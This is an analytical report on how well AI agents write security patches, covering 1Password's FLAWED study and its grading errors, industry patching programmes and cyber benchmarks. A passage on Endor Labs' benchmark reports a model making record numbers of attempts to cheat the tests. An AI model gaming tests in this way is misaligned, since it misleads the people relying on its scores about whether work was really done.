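According to the team's web page, 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs*, 17% of the patches were robust fixes. This is about what remains of the 26% that were clean fixes after removing the third that were fragile. In eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, Hoodlet describes the figure as 17% of the clean fixes, which is probably a slip because that would be only 4% of all patches. A fragile patch may still work, since the graders judged that it closed every known route.

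### What 6,080 patches of six vulnerabilities can show

1Password says that the rate of clean fixes varied considerably between the six vulnerabilities. This makes the sample much less informative than its size suggests. There are about 1,013 patches per vulnerability, so if ρ is again the correlation between two attempts at the same one, the sample is equivalent to

6,080 / (1 + 1,012ρ)

independent attempts. With a correlation of only 0.2, that is about 30 attempts, and the margin of error on the 26% is roughly 16 points either way. Even this assumes that the six are a random sample of complex vulnerabilities, when the researchers picked them by hand.

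The repetition is more useful for comparing conditions. If both models are given every prompt for all six vulnerabilities, a difference between prompts can't be due to one prompt being tested on easier bugs. The difference might still not hold for other vulnerabilities.

### The cost of an attempt and the cost of a fix

Writing and grading one patch cost $2.11 on average with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8. If both models had the average success rate, a clean fix would cost about $8 and $11, respectively. These amounts exclude the work of checking which patches are clean, and a developer would have to review about four on average to find one.

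Mierczuk and colleagues argue that this makes the exercise a poor use of experts' time. Their reasoning, quoted by Wheeler in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, is that anybody who understands a vulnerability well enough to judge a patch could usually have written a good one. This is plausible for a single patch to a complex vulnerability, but less convincing for several patches to the same vulnerability. The reviewer has to learn how the bug works only once, and can reject a patch after finding one way to exploit the bug that the patch leaves open. The study didn't test the argument, because it didn't measure how long reviewing or writing a patch took.

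### Wrong information in the prompt

According to 1Password, 31% of patches were clean fixes when the prompt contained only vetted, correct information, and 15% were when the prompt was wrong about the root cause or the right repair. A news report by eSecurityPlanet gives a second set of figures, "fix rates" for three kinds of guidance, and HeadTopics' Japanese news report *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証* gives rates of clean fixes for two of those kinds.

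| Guidance in the prompt | Fix rate | Clean fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.0% | 31% |
| None | 50.4% | 24.7% |
| Wrong | 15.2% | 7.4% |

These numbers are consistent if the "fix rate" includes fixes that changed the program's behaviour, because then roughly half the fixes are clean in every row. If so, 1Password's announcement compared a 31% rate of clean fixes with a 15% rate of all fixes. The rate of clean fixes would actually have fallen from 31% to about 7%, and the announcement would understate one of the study's most important results.

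A plausible but wrong suggestion therefore seems much worse than no suggestion. HeadTopics adds that agents sometimes ran commands whose output contradicted the prompt, but followed the prompt anyway. This matters because bug reports often contain a mistaken diagnosis.

However, according to Wheeler's summary of a September review by the security company Trail of Bits, some prompts went beyond a mistaken diagnosis and told the agent to apply the wrong fix, while others prohibited testing. An agent that produces a bad patch by following such instructions has shown poor judgement, but it might have been able to repair the bug without them.

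The misleading prompts lowered the average, as critics say, but had only a modest effect on the headline figure. Even with correct information, only 31% of the patches were clean. The prompts had a much larger effect on whether the models fixed the vulnerability at all, if the 65.0% in the table is comparable with the overall 46.1%.

### What the graders missed

The harshest critique is flyingpenguin's blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, which accuses the company of publishing figures it knew to be wrong. Its main evidence comes from the paper, which reports that the automated grade matched the researchers' own on only 65.9% of the patches they reviewed.

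The worst grading errors concerned Copy Fail. The graders had instructions to treat the maintainers' fix as correct, but they had only the first version, which contained an off-by-one error that the maintainers corrected in their next change. When the researchers compared the patched functions with the corrected code, they found the same error in 129 of 400 patches by GPT-5.5 and 119 of 383 by Claude Opus 4.8. The graders had noticed it in 14 of the GPT-5.5 patches and 10 of the Claude patches, and missed it in the other 224.

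Using the maintainers' fix as an answer key is generally risky. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities that needed several patches, describes a fix for CVE-2018-7191 that added a check on device names. The check created a new vulnerability, which a later patch had to remove. The study warns researchers not to assume that patched code is safe. To address this problem, PatchBench's developers checked every reference fix by hand.

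The Chrome bug was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. According to flyingpenguin, about 40% of the patches that used the right overall design moved this mistake into a callback (a function the program runs later) instead of removing it. The graders rated many of these patches as clean fixes.

flyingpenguin concludes that the graders missed most of the defects they were meant to catch. That is true of the off-by-one error but can't be true overall. The graders found something wrong with 74% of the patches. If they were usually right about those, there weren't enough patches left for them to have missed most of the defects.

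### Which way the errors push the result

Both documented errors made the models look better than they were. If the 224 missed regressions count as new vulnerabilities, the share of patches that introduced one rises from 4.5% to about 8.2%. The share of clean fixes falls by up to 3.7 percentage points, depending on how many of the 224 the graders had rated clean.

The effect of the Chrome errors is harder to calculate because only some of the patches used the right design. In the most extreme case, if all of the roughly 1,080 Chrome patches had used it and the graders had called every bad one clean, correcting the errors would remove another 7 points. Correcting both errors could lower the rate of clean fixes to as low as about 15%, but the real correction is probably much smaller.

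The 65.9% agreement rate doesn't show what the disagreements were about or which way the errors went. There were five grades, so some disagreements may have been over, for example, whether a working fix also changed the program's behaviour. If the reviewed patches were typical, a 34% disagreement rate alone would be compatible with a true rate of clean fixes anywhere between 0% and 60%.

There is a reason to expect that even unbiased mistakes would flatter the models. When most patches are bad, there are more bad patches to accept by mistake than good ones to reject. Suppose the graders accept a share a of the bad patches and reject a share r of the good ones. If p is the true share of clean fixes, the graders will report

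p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

In Sarker and Lahiri's trial, a model that read patches without running them wrongly accepted 21% of the bad ones and rejected 19% of the good ones. At those error rates, if a grader reported that 26% of patches were clean, only about 8% would be. A grader that is right about 80% of the time can therefore report a score about three times the true rate. The graders in FLAWED had the maintainers' fix to compare with and may have done better, so the 8% is only an illustration.

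A grader that is shown the official fix may also reject a good patch for solving the problem differently, as five of the tests in CVE-Bench did, which would make the models look worse. On balance, the evidence suggests that 26% is too high for these six vulnerabilities and prompts, but it isn't strong enough to support a corrected figure.

The flyingpenguin post itself says that the paper overcounted clean fixes and undercounted new vulnerabilities. This weakens the argument of people who cite the grading errors in defence of AI patching.

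### The patches that blocked the exploit

The Trail of Bits review produced a much more favourable result. Wheeler reports that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the bug, excluding cases where the agent had apparently used the official fix.

The 86% is consistent with the 26% because the two figures measure different things. The 86% comes from the PoC check alone, so it is useful for judging whether an agent can stop a known attack, but not for deciding whether to merge its patch without a careful review.

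The gap is still unusually wide. If the 86% holds for all the patches, only about 30% of those that blocked the exploit were clean fixes. In PatchBench, where the bugs were also hard, the comparable figure for Codex was about twice as high. The misleading prompts and the choice of complex vulnerabilities probably explain much of the difference. The graders may also have been too strict about changes in behaviour.

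The review also objected that both models ran only at their default reasoning settings (medium for GPT-5.5 and high for Claude Opus 4.8). Higher settings might have produced better patches. But many developers never change the defaults, and 1Password says it meant to imitate ordinary working conditions. It now concedes that its constraints may have limited the agents' performance. Both models have successors, so the scores are a little dated.

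### Who gains from the result

1Password was launching a new research team and benefited from the attention, though it doesn't sell a patching tool. The team's web page shows the headline percentages directly above offers for the company's security products. According to flyingpenguin, the abstract and the original announcement gave the 26.0% without mentioning the grading errors described later in the paper. That was a serious omission, because most readers only see the summary.

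The accusation of disinformation goes too far, though. The researchers found the errors themselves and reported them in the paper. They also released all 6,480 patches and the software, so anyone can regrade them. The known errors made the result less dramatic, which is evidence against deliberate exaggeration.

Some of the critics have interests too. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the company's partnership with OpenAI to find and fix bugs in open-source projects, and the 1Password paper criticises two patches from that programme. Hussain's *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (2026) notes that all three of the paper's authors came to 1Password from Trail of Bits, where Hussain had also worked.

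Hussain's own objections are mostly about scholarship. The paper cites only 19 sources, and it claims that there is very little earlier work without mentioning Meta's AutoPatchBench. It calls comments from three people in the industry "peer review." One diagram is missing the asterisks that are supposed to mark the steps agents carry out. These faults are a reason to put less trust in the claims that readers can't check, but they don't affect the released patches.

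The paper and the revised announcement also differ on what the researchers expected. In the paper, they predicted that the models would fail or add new vulnerabilities more than 30% of the time. The announcement says they predicted a success rate above 67%, which makes the result look more surprising.

Unlike the study's critics, Bressers (2026) praised its scientific approach in a podcast interview, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*. But the interview's title, like many news reports, leaves out that the six vulnerabilities were chosen for their complexity. 1Password has since added the words "complex" and "novel" to the titles of the paper and the announcement.

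### Findings that don't depend on the exact score

The count of 248 patches with the off-by-one error is reliable because it came from comparing code, without a grader. Two models from different companies made the same mistake as the kernel's maintainers, at rates of 32% and 31%. A second model is therefore a weak safeguard against this kind of error, whether it writes the patch or reviews it.

The models' tendency to block only the attack route shown in the PoC also seems real. Mierczuk and colleagues saw it when they read the patches, and the automated attacker in *P2Patch* exposed the same weakness by running new exploits against patches for other vulnerabilities. HeadTopics describes a related fault, in which the agent fixed the code in front of it but missed related code in another file. That fault would do the most harm when the official fix spans several files, as the fixes in this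 study do.

The effect of wrong guidance is probably real too, although its size is uncertain. If the graders made mistakes at the same rates for every prompt, the mistakes would have made the gap between good and bad guidance look smaller than it was. The main risk is that the graders were harsher on patches that followed the wrong suggestion because those looked less like the official fix, but this seems unlikely to explain a fall from 65% to 15%.

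The study offers much less support for its broadest claim, that an unreviewed AI patch does more harm than good on average. By the graders' count, 46% of the patches fixed the vulnerability without adding another, and fewer than 5% added one, or about 8% after correcting for Copy Fail. Many of the remaining patches left the program roughly as vulnerable as before. The claim holds only if one gives heavy weight to changed behaviour, or to maintainers closing a bug report because they wrongly believe the problem is solved. Both harms are real, but the study measured neither.

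The study also did not compare the models with human developers. The earlier estimate that 12% of human security patches are defective comes from ordinary vulnerabilities. Developers would surely do worse on these six, since even the maintainers' first fix for Copy Fail would not have counted as clean.

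## AI-written patches in real projects and the developers' own scores

When somebody sends a patch to a real project, a maintainer decides whether to accept it. Maintainers know their own code, so they can catch mistakes that tests miss, such as trusting a packet's length field in Wireshark. But many are short of time, and they sometimes approve bad patches, as the Linux developers did with their first fix for Copy Fail. A maintainer's approval is therefore good evidence that a patch is useful but weaker evidence that it is correct.

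Google, Anthropic and OpenAI run programmes that use AI to find or fix vulnerabilities in other people's software. The programmes differ in who writes the patches, which makes their figures hard to compare.

### CodeMender

CodeMender is Google's agent for repairing vulnerable code. In the six months before Google DeepMind (2025) announced it in October 2025, open-source projects accepted 72 of its security fixes. Some of these projects had as many as 4.5 million lines of code. The 72 fixes show that the agent can do useful work, but its success rate is unknown without the number of fixes that projects refused.

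In July 2026, Google connected the CodeMender agent to OSS-Fuzz. According to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), when OSS-Fuzz finds a memory error in a C or C++ project, the agent receives the crash details and the source code. It explores several possible causes in parallel and then writes a patch, which must compile, stop the crash and pass the project's functionality tests. A Google engineer reviews the patch before the maintainers see it.

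The human review probably matters a lot, given how many patches Team Atlanta's reviewers rejected after similar checks. Google calls its review a temporary measure for the beta phase and has not said how many patches its engineers hold back or how many the maintainers accept.

### Project Glasswing

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets selected organisations scan their own code with its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had access in early April and found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations.

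The patch figures come from Anthropic's scans of open-source projects, which also used the model. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) gives the number of flaws the model flagged. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, reproduces Anthropic's count of disclosures and patches for 22 May. A news report reposted on longform.social adds the figures for the more serious bugs.

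| Stage | All severities | High or critical |
|---|---|---|
| The model flagged a possible vulnerability | 23,019 | 6,202 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 1,596 | 530 |
| The maintainers patched it | 97 | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 6% of the 1,596 vulnerabilities that Anthropic reported, and 14% of the 530 serious bugs. If the serious bugs are among the 1,596, maintainers had patched only 22 of the other 1,066 (2%), presumably because they dealt with the serious ones first. The biggest drop in numbers came before patching, because Anthropic had reported only 7% of what its model flagged.

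Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, finds it suspicious that maintainers had patched almost none of the bugs, and objects that Anthropic withheld the details. He is right that outsiders couldn't check the figures, but the low number is less strange than he suggests. The project was only about seven weeks old, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report bugs more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

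That request suggests the maintainers were writing most of the patches themselves. If so, the 6% measures how fast they worked and is almost no evidence of how well Claude can repair code. The 6% may also be slightly too low, because Anthropic counts only the patches it knows about, and for 9 of the 97 the maintainers had released a fix without a public advisory.

### Patch the Planet

Daybreak, OpenAI's programme of security tools and services, includes Patch the Planet, which helps open-source maintainers. OpenAI launched Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits on 22 June 2026. As OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes, Trail of Bits engineers use OpenAI's models to look for vulnerabilities, check every finding by hand, and develop patches to suit each project. The maintainers decide what to accept.

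In the first week, Trail of Bits sent 64 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) to 19 projects, which merged 37 of them. Far fewer than 37 may have been vulnerability fixes, because some of the pull requests added tests, automatic security scans or new features. Trail of Bits says its best contributions were arguably not bug fixes. The engineers also reported a group of problems to aiohttp, a Python library for web clients and servers, whose maintainers wrote all eight fixes themselves and merged them within hours.

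By 5 November, the programme covered 72 codebases. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* gives these totals:

| Status | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2,055 | 100% |
| Confirmed, but without a patch | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written and waiting for the maintainers | 207 | 10% |
| Patch merged | 472 | 23% |

The 23% is much higher than Glasswing's 6%, but the difference is very weak evidence about the two companies' models. Patch the Planet had been running for four and a half months, it supplies patches along with its reports, and its maintainers had agreed to take part.

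In a case study, Mierczuk and colleagues present two Patch the Planet patches as an example of the limitations of AI-generated repairs. They say their program FLAWED would have helped defenders notice the problem. Two patches picked by critics can't be used to estimate an error rate. But if the criticism is right, Patch the Planet's expert review doesn't catch everything. Neither OpenAI nor the projects concerned appear to have replied publicly to the case study.

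OpenAI gives far larger numbers for Codex Security, its tool for scanning code. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), people had marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and software had judged over 500,000 more to be fixed. These numbers don't show who wrote the fixes. If the two groups don't overlap, no person confirmed about seven in eight of the fixes. OpenAI doesn't give the total number of findings, so we can't calculate what share was fixed.

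### Why most of the reported bugs are still open

A bug report goes through several steps before users get a fix, and an agent that writes patches speeds up only one of them. Someone first has to check whether the report is correct. Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical without explicit guidance, and that written descriptions of a project's security rules greatly reduced false alarms. VulnCheck, which examined Glasswing's results, describes a set of findings with three false positives, one ordinary bug and one confirmed vulnerability. A maintainer may also discover that an attacker can't reach the faulty code, or that someone else has already reported the bug.

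Disclosure rules affect which bugs the public can count. Anthropic explains that, by convention, researchers publish a vulnerability 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that is sooner. This gives users time to update, but it also means a project may have fixed a bug weeks before anyone outside hears of it.

Writing and reviewing patches takes maintainers' time, and there are few maintainers. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year. After a maintainer accepts a patch, the project still has to release a new version and users have to install it.

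People can do all this quickly when they are motivated. The eight aiohttp fixes are one example. In another, Mozilla patched a Firefox vulnerability that OpenAI had found two days before the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox withdrew.

OpenAI and Trail of Bits both say that finding bugs is now easy and that the bottleneck has moved to the work afterwards, which includes checking reports, judging their severity, persuading maintainers and coordinating disclosure. Shi and colleagues concluded the opposite from CyberGym-E2E, but that benchmark covers only finding a bug and writing code that passes the tests.

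The backlog of 1,376 confirmed issues gives the companies' position some support. Even with frontier models and professional engineers, Patch the Planet produced reports about three times as fast as patches. A shortage of engineers to check the patches would have the same effect, so the gap doesn't show that the models are bad at writing them. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to stress the problem, since it sells tools for solving it.

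### What the counts leave out

Patch the Planet's figures have no category for refused patches. The 472 merged patches and 207 open ones add up to 679, the number of patches written. The page probably leaves out refused patches or returns those issues to the queue, though it's possible that no maintainer in the 72 codebases refused any. The share of patches merged, 70% (472 of 679), is therefore probably not an acceptance rate.

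The programmes also choose which projects and bugs they work on. CodeMender's work with OSS-Fuzz covers only memory errors for which a crashing input already exists, the conditions in which agents did best on benchmarks. Google sends nothing to projects that restrict AI-written code, so the maintainers most likely to refuse a patch never receive one. Patch the Planet selects from maintainers who apply. Its page quotes several who are delighted with the results, but Trail of Bits chose the quotes.

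Human editing is harder to account for. A merged patch might be exactly what the model wrote, or an engineer might have rewritten most of it. One maintainer says the patches worked and needed only minor tweaks, but a Trail of Bits engineer had already worked on them by then, so the score is for the model and the engineer together. To separate the two, a company would have to publish the model's first version of each patch alongside the merged one.

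Maintainers don't usually report back when an accepted patch turns out to be wrong. A count of merged patches includes any wrong patches as successes until somebody finds them.

### What companies test when they launch a model

The AI companies often discuss patching, but most of the cybersecurity scores they publish measure how well models find or exploit vulnerabilities. The table lists the outside benchmarks reported on several model launch pages from June 2026 onwards.

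| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Models whose launch pages include it |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a known vulnerability | GPT-5.5-Cyber, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber |
| ExploitGym | Turn a known vulnerability into an attack that runs code | GPT-5.5-Cyber, GPT-5.6-Cyber, Gemini 4 Carbon |
| ExploitBench | Turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full attack | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
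| SEC-bench Pro | Find a vulnerability and write a PoC | GPT-5.5-Cyber, Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Neon |
| CWE-bench | Find a vulnerability and repair it | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Neon |

Only CWE-bench requires a patch, and only Google's pages include it. The page for Gemini 4 Neon also lists WebExploitBench, which, judging by its name, is about attacks.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, adds three internal tests. They measure how often the model complies with advanced security requests, how serious the new vulnerabilities it finds are, and how well it reports vulnerabilities. None of them measures patching. The page has a section on finding and patching vulnerabilities in real software, but the only completed fix it describes is one Google made to a Chrome flaw that OpenAI had reported.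 However, OpenAI trained this model partly to write exploits, and recommends the general model GPT-5.6 Sol for most defensive work.

The same gap is more surprising in Google's case, because its agent CodeMender is meant for patching. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) described how Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber performed inside CodeMender, but the results it discussed all concern detection. They came from CyberGym, from an internal test of finding bugs in programs such as Chrome and Safari, and from a trial of scanning new changes to Chrome's code.

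Anthropic's headline cyber evaluations for Claude Fable 5 also mostly measured offence, according to Compagna (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs. On Endor Labs' own benchmark of 200 vulnerability-fixing tasks, Fable 5 passed the functionality tests in 59.8% of tasks but the security tests in only 19.0%. Compagna also reports record numbers of timeouts and attempts to cheat, so the test conditions may partly explain the low score.

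The emphasis on attacks is probably partly because companies run many of these tests to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Under its safety framework, for example, OpenAI assesses whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. A patching score wouldn't help much with that decision. But customers can't learn from an exploitation score whether a model can fix software, as Google DeepMind's published comparison for Gemini 4 illustrates (figures are percentages).

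| Model | CWE-bench | ExploitGym | SEC-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 71.0 | 54.8 | 88.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.0 | 42.0 | 83.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.0 | 42.4 | 85.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.0 | 34.5 | – |

Carbon leads Opus 5.5 by 20 points at exploiting vulnerabilities but by only 4 at finding and repairing them. Part of the 20-point gap could come from some models refusing to write attacks.

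### The benchmark on which GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Claude Mythos 5

In June, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported that OpenAI's model scored 85.6% and Anthropic's 83.8%. The Decoder gave the same figures. Neowin also said that patching was now the bigger bottleneck, so a reader could easily assume that the score was related to patching.

The benchmark was CyberGym, which measures whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities, as OpenAI correctly says in its announcement. It doesn't test repair. Google calls it the standard benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, which is a slight overstatement because the agent usually starts with a description of the vulnerability.

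The 1.8-point lead is also small, about 27 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks. If the companies ran their own models, differences in the harness or the budget could explain the gap. Google notes that the rival scores in its own CyberGym comparison came from the companies that made the models.

Models have improved quickly at this skill, with CyberGym scores rising from GPT-5's 22.0% in 2025 to 85.6%. That leaves little room for the benchmark to separate the best models.

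### Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber's 47.2% on CWE-bench

Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports that the model scored 47.2% on CWE-bench, compared with 47.8% for "a leading frontier model" that cost much more to run. An outside company, Collinear AI, built the benchmark and ran the test. Google describes CWE-bench as a test of patching, but the agent has to find the vulnerability as well as patch it. The model may therefore be much better than its score suggests at patching a bug somebody has pointed out.

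Collinear AI (2026) launched the benchmark on 2 September with 100 tasks covering 54 types of weakness. Claude Fable 5 led with 47%, and every model failed the same 18 tasks. The two models that scored 47.2% and 47.8% were effectively tied. In the November version, each agent attempts every task four times. If that was already the rule in September, the two scores correspond to 189 and 191 successes in 400 attempts.

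The November version has 250 tasks and 185 types of weakness. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues plant the new vulnerabilities in projects that already had a known one. Their checks must reject the published fix for the known vulnerability, so an agent can't succeed by remembering that fix.

In one of the September tasks, for example, the project had a known flaw in how it cancelled login tokens, and Collinear AI had added another route to the same weakness. Three of the four leading agents repaired the documented routes but missed the new one, so they got no credit. They may have been relying on memory, as the company suggests, or stopped looking once they had found the documented routes.

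Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did more than most to make their checks fair. They had panels of AI judges examine patches in working copies of each project, then reviewed the cases where the judges and the automatic checks disagreed. When a check had rejected a valid repair, they rewrote it to test what the program does instead of how the patch looks. They added more attacks when a check had accepted an incomplete repair. The judges' verdicts did not count toward the final scores.

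Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.1% in November, about 20 points higher than Fable 5's 47% in September, but it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to better models. The tasks had changed, and none of the three models that Collinear AI named in September appears in the November ranking.

The leaders are also too close to rank with much confidence. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.0% in Google's table and 64.2% in the November paper, a larger gap than the one between the paper's top four agents, which are within three points of each other. They do differ in consistency. Astra repaired 138 tasks on all four attempts and failed 68 every time. Opus 5.5 repaired 132 on all four attempts but failed only 52 every time, so it gains more from another try.

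Results also depend on the kind of software. The best agent repaired 75.0% of the C and C++ tasks on an average attempt, but no agent got above 58.6% in Python. The hardest types of flaws to repair involved logging in and deciding which requests to trust. Many repair benchmarks cover only memory errors in C and C++, so they may make agents look better at patching than they are on other software.

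DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 57.6% and cost an average of 4 cents per attempt, compared with $1.85 for Opus 5.5. Each successful repair cost about 7 cents with DeepSeek and $2.76 with Opus. As on CVE-Bench, the cheaper model could still cost more overall once somebody has to weed out its wrong patches.

Collinear AI sells training environments and test-graded data to companies that build models, so it benefits if they try to raise their CWE-bench scores. It has published 100 of the 250 tasks with their reference patches and kept the other 150 private. Future models may be trained on the published tasks, but the leading agents currently score about the same on both sets.

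Google says its Chrome security team found that Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber produced 2.6 times as many correct patches for Chrome vulnerabilities as the best commercial models. This is Google's strongest claim about patching, but it is harder to check. Google doesn't name those models or explain how the team decided which patches were correct. It also doesn't give the number of patches, so the ratio could come from 13 patches against 5.
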